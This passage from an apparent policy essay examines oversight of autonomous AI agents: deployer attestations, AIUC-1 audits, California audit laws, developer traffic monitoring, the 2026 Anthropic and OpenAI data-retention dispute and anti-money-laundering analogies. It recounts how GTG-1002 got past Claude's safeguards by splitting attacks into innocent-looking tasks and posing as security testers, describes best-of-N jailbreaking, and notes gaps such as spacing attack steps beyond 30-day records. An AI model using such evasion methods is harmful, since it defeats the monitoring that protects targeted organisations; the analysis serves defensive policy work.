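An attestation is more credible if the deployer faces a penalty for false statements. The developer can write into the contract that a deployer loses access for misstating what its agent does. If the agent changes every week, the penalty also has to cover failing to update the attestation, because a statement that was accurate when the firm signed it in March may be out of date once the firm adds a tool in April.

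Penalties deter false attestations only if the developer is likely enough to detect them. Suppose that proper testing costs a firm $5,000, losing access would cost it $50,000, and the developer detects one false attestation in 50. The expected penalty for claiming tests that never happened is then $1,000, so lying is cheaper than testing. The developer would have to detect one false attestation in ten for the two to cost the same.

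### Microsoft's registration forms

Microsoft's Limited Access policy already restricts customers of sensitive services, such as identifying people by their faces and creating synthetic voices, to the uses they declare. A customer selects a use case on a registration form and agrees to the terms. Microsoft accepts only customers who work directly with its account teams and rejects forms sent from personal email addresses. It may later ask customers to verify their information again, but the policy doesn't mention audits. Since June 2020, Microsoft has barred US police departments from its Azure face recognition services, regardless of what they sign.

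Microsoft once applied a similar rule to general-purpose models. An earlier version of its *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service* said that customers "must attest to any and all use cases" and submit another form to add one. Under that rule, the invoice firm would have had to declare that it was using the model to pay bills.

Under Microsoft's newer terms, customers need to register only if they want to use specially designated models, turn off content filters or change abuse monitoring. The invoice firm would probably not have to declare anything. The terms don't give a reason for the change, but a plausible one is that Microsoft has so many ordinary customers. A developer that wanted attestations would probably do better to copy this rule and ask only customers who want something unusual, such as administrator rights for an agent.

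### Outside audits and AIUC-1

An auditor can look at things the developer can't, such as the code that enforces the $5,000 limit. The startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has written AIUC-1, a standard for such audits. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC had raised $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the standard has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society.

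An outside auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and AIUC tests the agent with thousands of adversarial prompts before issuing a certificate, according to Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm AIUC accredited in November. Schellman became the first authorized auditor in February (Schellman, 2026). Sensiba has also listed Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as auditors in the program. The Cloud Security Alliance says the process typically takes four to eight weeks.

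At least four companies announced certificates between March and November 2026. UiPath, which sells automation software, said in its announcement that its agents went through more than 2,000 evaluations, but not how many they failed. Fieldguide (2026), an audit software company, followed in May. KPMG (2026) had an internal agent certified in August after more than 900 tests. BlackLine, the closest match to the invoice agent, said in November that it was the first certified platform for financial operations (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). All four can afford an audit much more easily than a 40-person firm can.

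That number may grow. In October, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) joined AIUC in offering a certification for AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the certification as combining AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established type of accountants' report on a company's controls.

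AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter between annual audits. An agent that changes weekly goes through 52 versions a year, so one audit and four tests would cover at most five of them. A certificate is therefore decent evidence that a company knows how to build and test safeguards, but weak evidence about the agent it is currently running. A KPMG executive told CFO Dive that certification shows rigor but doesn't eliminate risk.

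Zeltser instead questions who controls the audit. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company seeking the certificate decides which agent and tools the audit covers. The company also chooses its auditor. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, whose inflated ratings of the companies that paid them contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt their own insurance business.

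*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a field experiment in Gujarat, India, that measured how much it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. Factories there had to hire their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

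Software audits differ from smokestack readings, and an AIUC-1 auditor has an international reputation to lose. But a developer could copy the design fairly easily by charging every customer that runs a high-autonomy agent the same audit fee and assigning the auditors itself.

### California's two audit laws

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing. One of them, SB 813, creates the status of *independent verification organization* for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), companies, universities, nonprofits and individuals can qualify. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop the criteria, and must consider applicants' technical staff, independence and conflicts of interest. An audited company may pay its verifier at market rates, but the payment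 can't depend on the result. The company can still choose its verifier, which was one of the problems in Gujarat.

AB 1405 regulates "covered AI audits", which assess the internal controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may offer or conduct these audits from 1 January 2029. They may not audit controls they designed, and they must sign and date a report that lists any deficiencies and anything within the audit's scope that they couldn't assess. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards automatically satisfy the independence rules. To register, an auditor pays a fee and describes its services, qualifications and methods but doesn't have to take an exam, so the registry also depends partly on self-certification.

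Neither law requires a deployer to have its agent checked. The definition of AI is broad enough to include the invoice agent, but SB 813 expressly doesn't require anyone to hire a verifier or undergo a covered audit to deploy or operate an AI system. California approves the verifiers but doesn't certify the agents. An AIUC-1 audit of the invoice agent probably wouldn't need a registered auditor unless it also assessed controls that state law requires.

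Earlier drafts of SB 813 offered companies a stronger reason to be audited. A 2025 version gave certified AI immunity from civil lawsuits, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A later version would have set up a state commission to write minimum standards, but legislators removed the commission in August 2026. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed that change but still called the bill premature. Under the final law, an audit done to a recognized standard is relevant in a lawsuit over harm but doesn't decide the case. Even if a deployer presents a clean audit, the injured party could still argue that the deployer was careless.

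Cost may limit demand for deeper checks. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, republished by Senator McNerney's office, reports that METR used about $400,000 in API credits to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI supplied the credits free, so METR depended on the company it was investigating. An audit of one invoice agent would be far smaller, but the firm would have to pay for it out of whatever the agent saves.

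### Records from the agent itself

Technical records can cover the weeks between audits. The developer could compute a *hash* of the system prompt and tool descriptions in each API request and compare it with a hash in the attestation. A hash is a short code that changes if even one character of the text changes. The developer would need to store only the hash, so the check might be possible under zero data retention if the contract allowed it.

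A hash shows that something has changed, but not whether the change matters. Correcting a typo and telling the agent to pay urgent invoices without a purchase order would both produce a new hash. The developer could have a model compare the old and new prompts and send only important changes to a person, but the developer would then have to keep the old prompt, which zero-retention customers do not allow.

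The firm's software could also hash its own code and settings, including the $5,000 limit, and sign the record with a cryptographic key. The signature would prove that someone with the firm's key made the record, but not that the agent is running the code the record describes.

Logs have a similar weakness. If each entry includes a hash of the one before it, an auditor can detect later deletions in the middle of the log, but not a payment that the software never recorded. To find unrecorded payments, the auditor would need to compare the log with the bank statement, which might list 40 payments when the log has only 38.

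Evidence from the bank is more reliable because the firm's programmer can't edit it. The firm could ask its bank to limit the agent's account to $25,000 a day and attach the bank's confirmation to the attestation. The programmer could then change the prompt every week without making that part of the attestation false.

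## Monitoring of autonomous use, and customers' objections to it

A bank can confirm a daily limit, but it won't notice if a thief uses the invoice firm's access key to run a different agent. The developer might notice, because the thief's prompts and tool results pass through its servers. How much a developer finds depends on how many requests it compares and how long it keeps them. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping more requests, and many of its business customers objected.

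### What a developer can compute from API traffic

The simplest check is a *classifier*, a program that scores a single request or reply for signs of a particular harm, such as code for breaking into a network. A developer can use it to block a reply before the customer receives it, and can run it even under zero data retention because it needs no stored data. But an honest security tester and a criminal may send the same request, and one request provides little context for telling them apart.

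A developer learns more by comparing requests than by judging each one alone. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. If each variation independently has a 1% chance of working, 300 variations have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success. A classifier that judges each request alone would block nearly all of them but probably still let at least one through, whereas a system that compares them could recognize the attack long before the last request.

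The use of stolen keys also becomes visible only over time. Each of a thief's requests may look ordinary, but they might arrive at unusual hours or use tools that the invoice firm has never used. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists the theft of business customers' credentials among the kinds of misuse the company has seen.

A developer can also estimate how autonomously an agent works. Agent software often sends the history of a task with each new request, so a single request may contain 60 tool calls in a row without a new message from a person. Timing can help show whether a person approved an action. If the bank's reply arrives half a second after the model proposes a payment, nobody approved that payment. A 40-second delay is ambiguous, because the finance manager may have looked at the payment or the bank may have been slow.

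The invoice agent looks highly autonomous by these measures, as does a lot of harmless software that runs overnight. A long chain of tool calls suggests that nobody is watching, which is not in itself a sign that anything is wrong. It is most useful when combined with other signals, such as the use of a hacking tool or a sudden change in the account's activity.

Some signals remain available under zero data retention. OpenAI classes usage statistics and billing information as system data, separate from customers' content, so it could probably count a customer's requests per hour without keeping any prompts. But it couldn't tell from the count whether the customer's agent was paying bills or scanning networks.

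### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic published the most detailed study of these signs, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, in February 2026. The study used sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and nearly a million tool calls from the company's public API. Claude rated the API calls for risk and autonomy, using a system designed to keep individual customers' conversations private.

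In Claude Code, the agent typically worked for about 45 seconds before stopping. The longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving every action to watching for trouble, which is a reasonable way to supervise an agent as long as someone is at the screen.

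About half of the tool calls on the API were for software engineering. Anthropic estimated that 73% of calls had a human involved in some way and that 0.8% were irreversible, such as an email to a customer. At that rate, a sample of a million calls would include about 8,000 irreversible actions.

The study's main limitation is that Anthropic couldn't link separate API requests into sessions. A night's work by the invoice agent would have appeared as a couple of hundred unrelated tool calls. Anthropic could therefore measure how long its own product runs unsupervised, but not how long customers' agents do, which a rule based on run length would require. Anthropic also couldn't see whether a person approved an action in the customer's software after the model proposed it, so the 73% is Claude's guess from the text of the request. The study covers only one developer, in a period before it released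 the Mythos and Fable models.

Other parties can see some of what the developer can't. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed three measures that different companies could share among themselves. One is agent identifiers, similar to the agent identities described earlier. Another is real-time monitoring, which can flag or stop an agent's actions. The third is activity logs, which record an agent's inputs and outputs so that investigators can reconstruct an incident.

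Chan and colleagues also considered agents that people run on their own machines, where no developer or large deployer can monitor them. Companies that supply the computing power or the tools could then do some of the monitoring. For the invoice agent, the bank could look for unusual payments even if the firm switched to an open-weight model. Chan and colleagues warned that more detailed records are more intrusive and could concentrate power in the companies that hold them.

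### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. It believes with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to Anthropic's November account, the group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and human operators stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per attack.

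The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and by claiming to work for a security company that was testing its defenses. A classifier that judged one task at a time had little evidence of an attack. The overall pattern was much more unusual, with thousands of requests, often several per second, which is far faster than a person could type.

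Anthropic detected the campaign through monitoring, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. It then took ten days to work out how far the operation extended, banning accounts as it identified them. Even at one request per second, an agent could make 864,000 requests in that time. Still, monitoring let Anthropic warn the affected organizations and give information to the authorities, which a system that only blocked individual requests would not have allowed. Anthropic is the only source for these facts, and it gave few details about what first alerted it.

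Attackers' agents have since begun to carry information between sessions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a more recent operation against roughly 50 organizations, which Anthropic reported in September 2026. An agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A check that keeps no data after a session ends could not link the theft of a password in one session to its use in another.

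### Why most flags are wrong

Longer records make patterns easier to find, but monitoring produces false alarms, just as identity checks do. Suppose a developer has 100,000 API customers, 20 of whom misuse its model, and its monitoring flags 95% of the misusers and 0.5% of the other customers. It would flag 19 misusers and about 500 honest customers. Fewer than 4% of the flags would be correct, even though the monitoring sounds very accurate.

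If the developer suspended everyone it flagged, it would cut off about 26 honest customers for every guilty one, so it has to investigate first. At half an hour per flag, the investigations would take about 260 hours. Two reviewers could do that in a month if they can read what each customer's agent was doing.

A second check of the flagged customers can reduce the number of false flags. Suppose it catches 90% of the guilty customers and wrongly flags only 5% of the innocent ones. About 17 guilty and 25 innocent customers would remain, so roughly 40% of the flags would be right. This works only if the second check uses different information. If the same scanning tool triggers both checks, both will wrongly flag the same honest security companies.

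Agents that send many requests are especially likely to trigger false flags. The invoice agent sends about 200 requests a night, or 6,000 in 30 nights. Even if a classifier wrongly flags only one harmless request in 10,000, the firm has about a 45% chance of at least one false flag over those 30 nights. A developer that investigated every flagged request would spend much of its time on customers whose accounts are most heavily automated.

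### The dispute over 30-day retention

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it began keeping all prompts and outputs from these models for 30 days, or longer if it flagged them or the law required it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* noted that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements and also applied on other companies' platforms. Customers could keep zero retention by staying with older models. The invoice firm would have noticed no change if it had never arranged zero retention.

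By default, no Anthropic staff could read the stored conversations. If an automated system flagged a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each access. When customers bought access to the models through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud platform, the stored data stayed with Amazon or Google.

This wasn't enough for many regulated businesses. Anthropic's account of their complaints, published in September, mentions the work of adding another company that holds sensitive data. A bank that adds one has to notify its customers, update contracts and satisfy its own rules on storage and audits. Many firms also face strict limits on who may read certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* concluded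 that customers' only objection had been to who carried out the review.

False alarms strengthen their objection. A law firm might accept an outsider reading a client's file if the firm's agent were attacking someone. But if most flags are wrong, most of the files outsiders open will belong to clients who did nothing unusual.

Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk* (2026) claimed that Microsoft, which resells Claude, told its employees the day after the launch not to use Fable 5 for work. The claim remains unconfirmed and Mentat is an obscure site, so this is weak evidence of how large customers behaved.

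Anthropic predicted in a company report that its data retention policy would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", according to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. OpenAI, its main competitor, did not follow. On 19 August, it previewed Private Safety Processing, a way to look for patterns across requests while keeping zero retention. Without naming Anthropic, OpenAI said that requirements to let a provider keep sensitive content conflict with many organizations' obligations. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) called the move "an immediate competitive wedge".

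On 1 September, Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and said that eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until the safeguards were ready. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* presented this as a response to pushback from businesses. The headline slightly overstates the change, because 30-day retention remained the default. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the temporary exemption is for customers' own internal business applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it, for example in response to misuse. In November, the company extended the exemption to Fable 5.2.

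### How the two systems work

Anthropic opened Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November, though not yet on Microsoft's platform. OpenAI planned to start rolling out Private Safety Processing in September. By early November, its documentation described the system as an option for zero-retention customers, with a setup guide and a technical white paper. OpenAI now requires it for zero-retention customers who use GPT-6 Cyber.

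| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content sits | In storage that the customer controls, for zero-retention customers | In the customer's own Amazon or Google cloud account, for 30 days |
| What runs on it | OpenAI's automated search for patterns across related requests | An automated search for patterns across requests, which Amazon or Google operates on some platforms |
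| Who sees a flag | The customer sees the full alert; OpenAI sees its category and severity | The customer sees a case file; Anthropic sees an alert and metadata |
| Who acts | OpenAI decides on enforcement, and the customer can appeal | The customer investigates and reports back; Anthropic can still suspend access under its usage policy |

The last row is the most important difference. OpenAI receives less information than it would from stored logs, but it still decides what to do. The customer can send OpenAI the underlying content to explain legitimate activity. When OpenAI previewed the system, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* pointed out that the company had said little about false positives. False positives matter a great deal here because an OpenAI employee who sees only "cyberattack, high severity" can't distinguish an authorized test from a real attack,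 and must either wait for the customer's explanation or act without it.

When Anthropic's system detects a possible problem, it creates a report called a Safety Case, which is unrelated to the structured risk arguments of the same name. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, lists its contents, including the type of harm, the status of the case and the identification numbers of the flagged transcripts. The customer's security team is the first to review the transcripts.

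Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic's documentation, that the stored safety records are in a protected format that the customer's own staff can't read directly. The staff would presumably have to look up the flagged activity in logs that they keep separately. A firm without good logs would know that something was wrong but have trouble finding out what. On Anthropic's own platform, the zero-retention promise also doesn't automatically cover data stored by some other features, including uploaded files and sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts.

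Jon Turow, Anthropic's head of safeguards for its most advanced models, told Metz that the software would do occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. An agent that sends several requests per second could do a lot of damage between two scans, so the classifiers that check each request as it arrives remain the only immediate defense. An attacker could also keep any two steps out of the same 30-day record by waiting five weeks between them. Help Net Security observed in September that Anthropic had argued for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" without explaining why that should be 30 days.

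OpenAI can end zero retention for particular customers in two ways. In the first, it stores their content encrypted on infrastructure it manages, and no human reviews it unless the law requires it. In the second, meant for severe risks, its staff may read content that its classifiers flag. Either way, OpenAI promises the customer written notice beforehand. This is fair to honest customers, but it would also warn criminals, who could stop or move to another supplier before OpenAI had recorded anything.

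Neither system hides the content from the developer's computers, which have to read a prompt to answer it. The developer promises that no employee will read it. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted in August that nobody outside OpenAI could check this claim until the white paper appeared. A white paper lets customers examine the design, but they still have to trust that the running system follows it. Metz reports that OpenAI is also testing *private inference*, which would hide prompts and answers from the company while its technology processes them. Any monitoring would then have to run inside the same sealed system.

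### What the customers won

Anthropic's rule applied without exceptions for 12 weeks, although the company had suspended Fable 5 for part of that time for unrelated reasons. By the end, Anthropic had promised large customers that their data would stay in their own cloud accounts and that no Anthropic employee would need to read it. It kept the 30 days of records and the automated search through them. Customers were thus able to change who holds the data and who reviews it, but they didn't end the monitoring. Many apparently didn't want to, since Anthropic says they asked for help in monitoring their own agents better.

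The customers with this power were not typical. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 of them, and its discussions included a quarter of the 100 largest American companies and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Eight members of a group representing the largest banks' security chiefs worked out who should hold the data and the keys. Help Net Security described these customers as a self-selected group of large buyers. A 40-person firm with the same worries about its clients' files would have had to accept the rule, use an older model or buy from someone else.

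Competition probably helped, though its effect is hard to separate from that of customers' pressure. Anthropic announced its system 13 days after OpenAI's preview, far too little time to design it with 100 companies, and Metz writes that Bloomberg had reported in August that the system was in development. Customers' complaints therefore seem to have started the work, and OpenAI's preview may have hurried the announcement or the temporary exemption. Anthropic also had an extra reason to keep its largest customers because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which it did in November.

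The temporary exemption should worry supporters of stricter controls. Anthropic had argued that checking each request separately was not enough against the most sophisticated misuse. But from September, it let eligible customers use the same models with only those checks for almost 12 weeks before the replacement was available. It reduced the risk by limiting the exemption mostly to internal applications, which keeps out anonymous members of the public. That limit offers less protection against a thief with an employee's key or an agent that exceeds its instructions.

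Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* adds that Anthropic had already decided not to require retention for the latest version of Opus, its next most capable line of models. A developer that wants to monitor high-autonomy use will probably have more success if it asks to do so only with its most dangerous models and lets customers hold the records. It would also help to build the storage system before announcing the rule.

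### When customers review their own alerts

Customers are in some ways better reviewers than the developer. In the example above, the developer's reviewers have to investigate about 500 honest customers whose business they don't know. If customers review their own alerts, each has only one to investigate. The security company can check in a minute whether a client ordered last night's test, and the invoice firm's finance manager may recognize a new supplier at once. A customer whose keys were stolen is the victim, so it has a strong reason to act quickly.

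The arrangement fails when the customer is the attacker. If the security company is a front for criminals, they learn from an alert that someone has noticed, and perhaps which transcripts gave them away. Banks, by contrast, must keep suspicious activity reports secret from the customers concerned. Anthropic also receives an alert and could ask questions or suspend the account, but it would have to act without seeing what happened. The risk is smaller while only selected organizations can use the system. It would grow if Anthropic opened the system to everyone or let more products pass zero retention on to their own customers, as some already can.

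An honest customer may also prefer not to know that its agent has done something wrong. Suppose a bank's agent breaks into another company's database while looking for information. The bank's security team would have to tell Anthropic that the bank may have committed a crime, and the bank's lawyers would probably want to discuss that first. A reviewer at the developer would not be reporting on her own employer, but she would still have a conflict of interest because the bank is her employer's customer. The contract could set a deadline for answering serious alerts and let the developer restrict the agent if the customer misses it.

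The greatest loss may be the ability to detect patterns that involve several customers. An attacker who had stolen keys from 30 companies could send one step of an attack through each. A developer with all the records in one place could connect the 30 steps. Anthropic says that good detection requires comparing data across accounts, but its announcement doesn't explain how this would work when each company's records are in a separate cloud account under separate keys. Anthropic could compare the alerts it receives, but steps that look harmless individually might not produce any.

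Developers would also find it harder to improve their monitoring. A reviewer who reads a wrongly flagged conversation can see why the classifier was wrong, and the developer can then correct it. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic doesn't see the conversation and doesn't use the data to train its classifiers. If customers report only that a flag was a false alarm, Anthropic can count these errors but can't examine what caused them. It could ask customers to share a few examples with the sensitive details removed, but the companies with the most unusual and informative false alarms may be the least willing to do so.

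Finally, someone has to read the alerts. A large bank has a security team that works through the night, while the invoice firm has one programmer, who is sometimes away. For a firm like that, review by the developer is probably safer, even though the firm would give up some privacy. As a compromise, an outside reviewer trusted by both sides could read the alerts. The reviewer would follow the same confidentiality rules as the customer's own staff and would have to tell the developer about confirmed misuse. Small firms could share a reviewer, as they already share outside accountants.

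## Anti-money-laundering rules as a model

Banks have had to investigate their own customers for decades. Under US anti-money-laundering rules, a bank that suspects a crime must report it to the government without telling the customer, and the law protects the bank from lawsuits over the report. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) considers these rules as one of several legal precedents for preventing catastrophic misuse of AI. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) also draws on financial transaction monitoring for lessons about governing AI models in use.

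### What banks have to do

The main US law, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, requires banks to keep records of customers' accounts and transactions and to report cash transactions above $10,000. Congress has kept adding duties, first to fight the drug trade and, after 2001, terrorism (Judge and Kashyap, *Anti-Money Laundering*, 2024). Many other countries have similar laws because the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body founded in 1989, publishes recommendations and assesses countries against them.

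The Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) administers the US rules. In a proposed reform, FinCEN (2026) lists what a bank's program must contain: internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training, independent testing and *customer due diligence*. Due diligence includes the identity checks described earlier, and the bank must also learn what a customer normally does so that it can recognize an unusual transaction. FATF recommends a risk-based approach, in which banks take simple measures with low-risk customers and concentrate on high-risk ones.

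If a bank suspects that a transaction involves a crime, it files a *suspicious activity report* with FinCEN, normally within 30 days. It doesn't need proof. Investigators at agencies such as the FBI can then search the reports. In urgent cases, such as suspected terrorism, the bank must also phone law enforcement immediately, according to ACAMS Today, a trade magazine.

| Part of the regime | A US bank | A US AI developer |
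|---|---|---|
| Risk-based due diligence | Learns more about riskier customers | Could ask the invoice firm for one sentence about its agent, and the security company for its tools and testing rules |
| Suspicious activity reports | Sends them to FinCEN | Has no equivalent agency to send them to |
| Legal protection | Has a statutory shield against lawsuits over reports | Relies on exceptions in privacy law and on its contracts |
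| Ban on warning the customer | Keeps every report secret | May show the customer an alert |
| Supervision | Government examiners inspect its program | Faces no comparable inspection of its customer checks |
| Fines | Can reach billions of dollars | Up to $1 million per violation of its own framework in California |

### Reporting a suspicious agent

The best-known dispute over reporting AI users concerns a chatbot rather than an agent. In June 2025, OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account after an automated review flagged messages about gun violence. Employees discussed alerting the Canadian police but decided against it, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had concluded the account didn't meet its standard for a report, an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical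 harm to others". Eight months after the ban, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

In September 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI for not warning the police. No court has held that an AI company has a duty to do so, as Sharma (2026) notes in *B.C. sues OpenAI*. The province has also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code, according to The Canadian Press's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026).

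If AI companies had the same low reporting threshold as banks, OpenAI would probably have had to file a report. It is much less clear that the report would have prevented the shooting because, as Diab points out in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, the police already knew a lot about the shooter. He cautions against treating AI providers like banks because chatbots process a huge amount of fictional and hypothetical violence, and the company usually lacks the personal context to tell which threats are credible. He expects that a legal duty to report would lead to overreporting.

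This objection is weaker for agents. A chatbot user who describes a shooting may be writing a novel, whereas an agent that logs in to a hospital's server with a stolen password has already acted. The developer still needs to know whether the hospital agreed to a security test. A reporting rule could therefore focus on actions that conflict with what the customer has declared, such as an attack on a system outside the agreed scope, and on banned owners who return under another name.

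It is unclear who should receive the reports. Local police could do little with a report about an agent scanning networks in nine countries. California and EU law already require developers to report certain incidents (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*), but a customer who merely looks suspicious isn't an incident. The voluntary promises quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) didn't cover customers either. Anthropic and Google DeepMind said they would contact governments, or aimed to, about models that crossed a danger threshold.

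Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed reporting safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. Reports about suspicious customers seem better sent to a single national office than to many recipients, because they would name people who may be innocent. The office could also connect reports from several developers. De Mello Barreto gives this as a reason for central reporting, since a user banned by one developer can move to another.

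A duty to report may also discourage developers from monitoring. US law requires online services to report images of child sexual abuse that they find, but not to search for them. Courts have upheld the law partly because, as one put it, "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". A similar rule for AI would let developers avoid having to report by not monitoring, and zero data retention would make that easier. Requiring developers to keep records, as the Bank Secrecy Act requires of banks, would partly solve this problem. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1974, but de Mello Barreto thinks courts may protect AI conversations more strongly than bank records because conversations can reveal intimate thoughts. The invoice agent's traffic is much more like bank records than intimate conversation, so a rule limited to business agents might be easier to defend.

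### Legal protection and secrecy

A bank that files a report "shall not be liable to any person" for filing it or for failing to tell the customer, under a clause quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Liability shield*. Federal courts have disagreed about the scope of this protection, according to Money Laundering News' *Just How Safe Is the SAR Safe Harbor Provision* (2018).

Developers have to rely on narrower exceptions. US privacy law lets a provider disclose communications if it reasonably believes someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. An agent that copies a retailer's customer database probably puts no one in such danger, so the developer would need another basis for reporting it, such as the customer's consent in the contract. A law modeled on the legal protection banks have when they report would remove much of the doubt about what developers may disclose. It should probably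 protect only reports made in good faith, because some developers sell their own agents and could otherwise report a competing builder to harm its business.

Banks' legal protection covers reporting suspicious activity but not refusing customers. A developer that refuses a customer relies mainly on its contract. The U.S. Code (2020) has a separate safe harbor for "keep open directives", under which a bank keeps a suspicious account open at law enforcement's request. Keeping a suspicious agent running would be riskier, because it might break into more systems while investigators watched.

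The secrecy rule conflicts with how developers now handle alerts. FinCEN's *Disclosure Prohibited* tells money services businesses, such as money transmitters, not to give a customer any information that would reveal a report, but the new monitoring systems from OpenAI and Anthropic show alerts to the customer. A law could allow both practices if developers kept showing alerts but never revealed whether they had filed a report, much as a bank can ask a customer about an odd payment without saying whether it has reported it. Even without that information, an alert can warn a criminal customer, so developers could withhold alerts in the most serious cases. However, an honest firm whose agent is malfunctioning needs to know immediately.

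### Correspondent banking and agent platforms

A small bank often can't make payments abroad by itself, so it opens an account with a larger foreign bank, its correspondent, in an arrangement called *correspondent banking*. The correspondent processes payments for people it has never met and relies on the smaller bank's checks. Since 2001, US law has required extra due diligence on foreign banks that hold such accounts. The correspondent examines the smaller bank's controls but doesn't normally repeat that bank's checks on every customer.

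Developers are in a similar position when they sell through a cloud reseller or an agent platform. For example, HubSpot's Breeze runs on OpenAI models, so OpenAI could act as the correspondent. OpenAI would examine how HubSpot checks its customers and could test those checks with fake applications, as government investigators did with Energy Star. The invoice firm would then have to prove its identity only once, to HubSpot.

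Banks can also trace payments through the chain. Under FATF's Travel Rule, basic information about the parties accompanies a transfer from one financial institution to the next, as Mondaq's *FATF revises AML standards for certain funds transfers* explains. An agent platform could similarly attach a customer code to each request and keep the names to itself. If OpenAI then saw 30 suspicious requests with the same code, it could ask the platform to stop that customer instead of cutting off all of the platform's customers.

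But the platform would have a conflict of interest, because it earns money from the customers it would be checking. Banks have the same conflict, and nearly every large US and Western European bank has paid fines for money-laundering violations, according to the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025). Penalties may not solve the problem, since research summarized in the post found that large fines had, if anything, a positive effect on banks' share prices.

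### How well the rules have worked

Anti-money-laundering rules have worked very badly by the most common measure, the share of criminal money seized. Judge and Kashyap cite a 2011 UN estimate that the system captures 0.2% of illicit money flows. The highest estimate they found, from Europol in 2016, was 1.1%. These estimates divide the amount seized, which the authorities can count, by a rough guess at all criminal money.

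Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) estimates that anti-money-laundering rules have less than a 0.1% effect on criminal finances and that compliance costs more than a hundred times the money recovered. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the underlying figures. Authorities intercept about $3 billion a year out of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds, and compliance costs more than $300 billion. Pol acknowledges that the data are poor and the findings can't be definitive. Still, the share intercepted would be tiny under almost any plausible estimate of criminal funds. Even if criminals generated only $1 trillion, $3 billion would be 0.3% of it.

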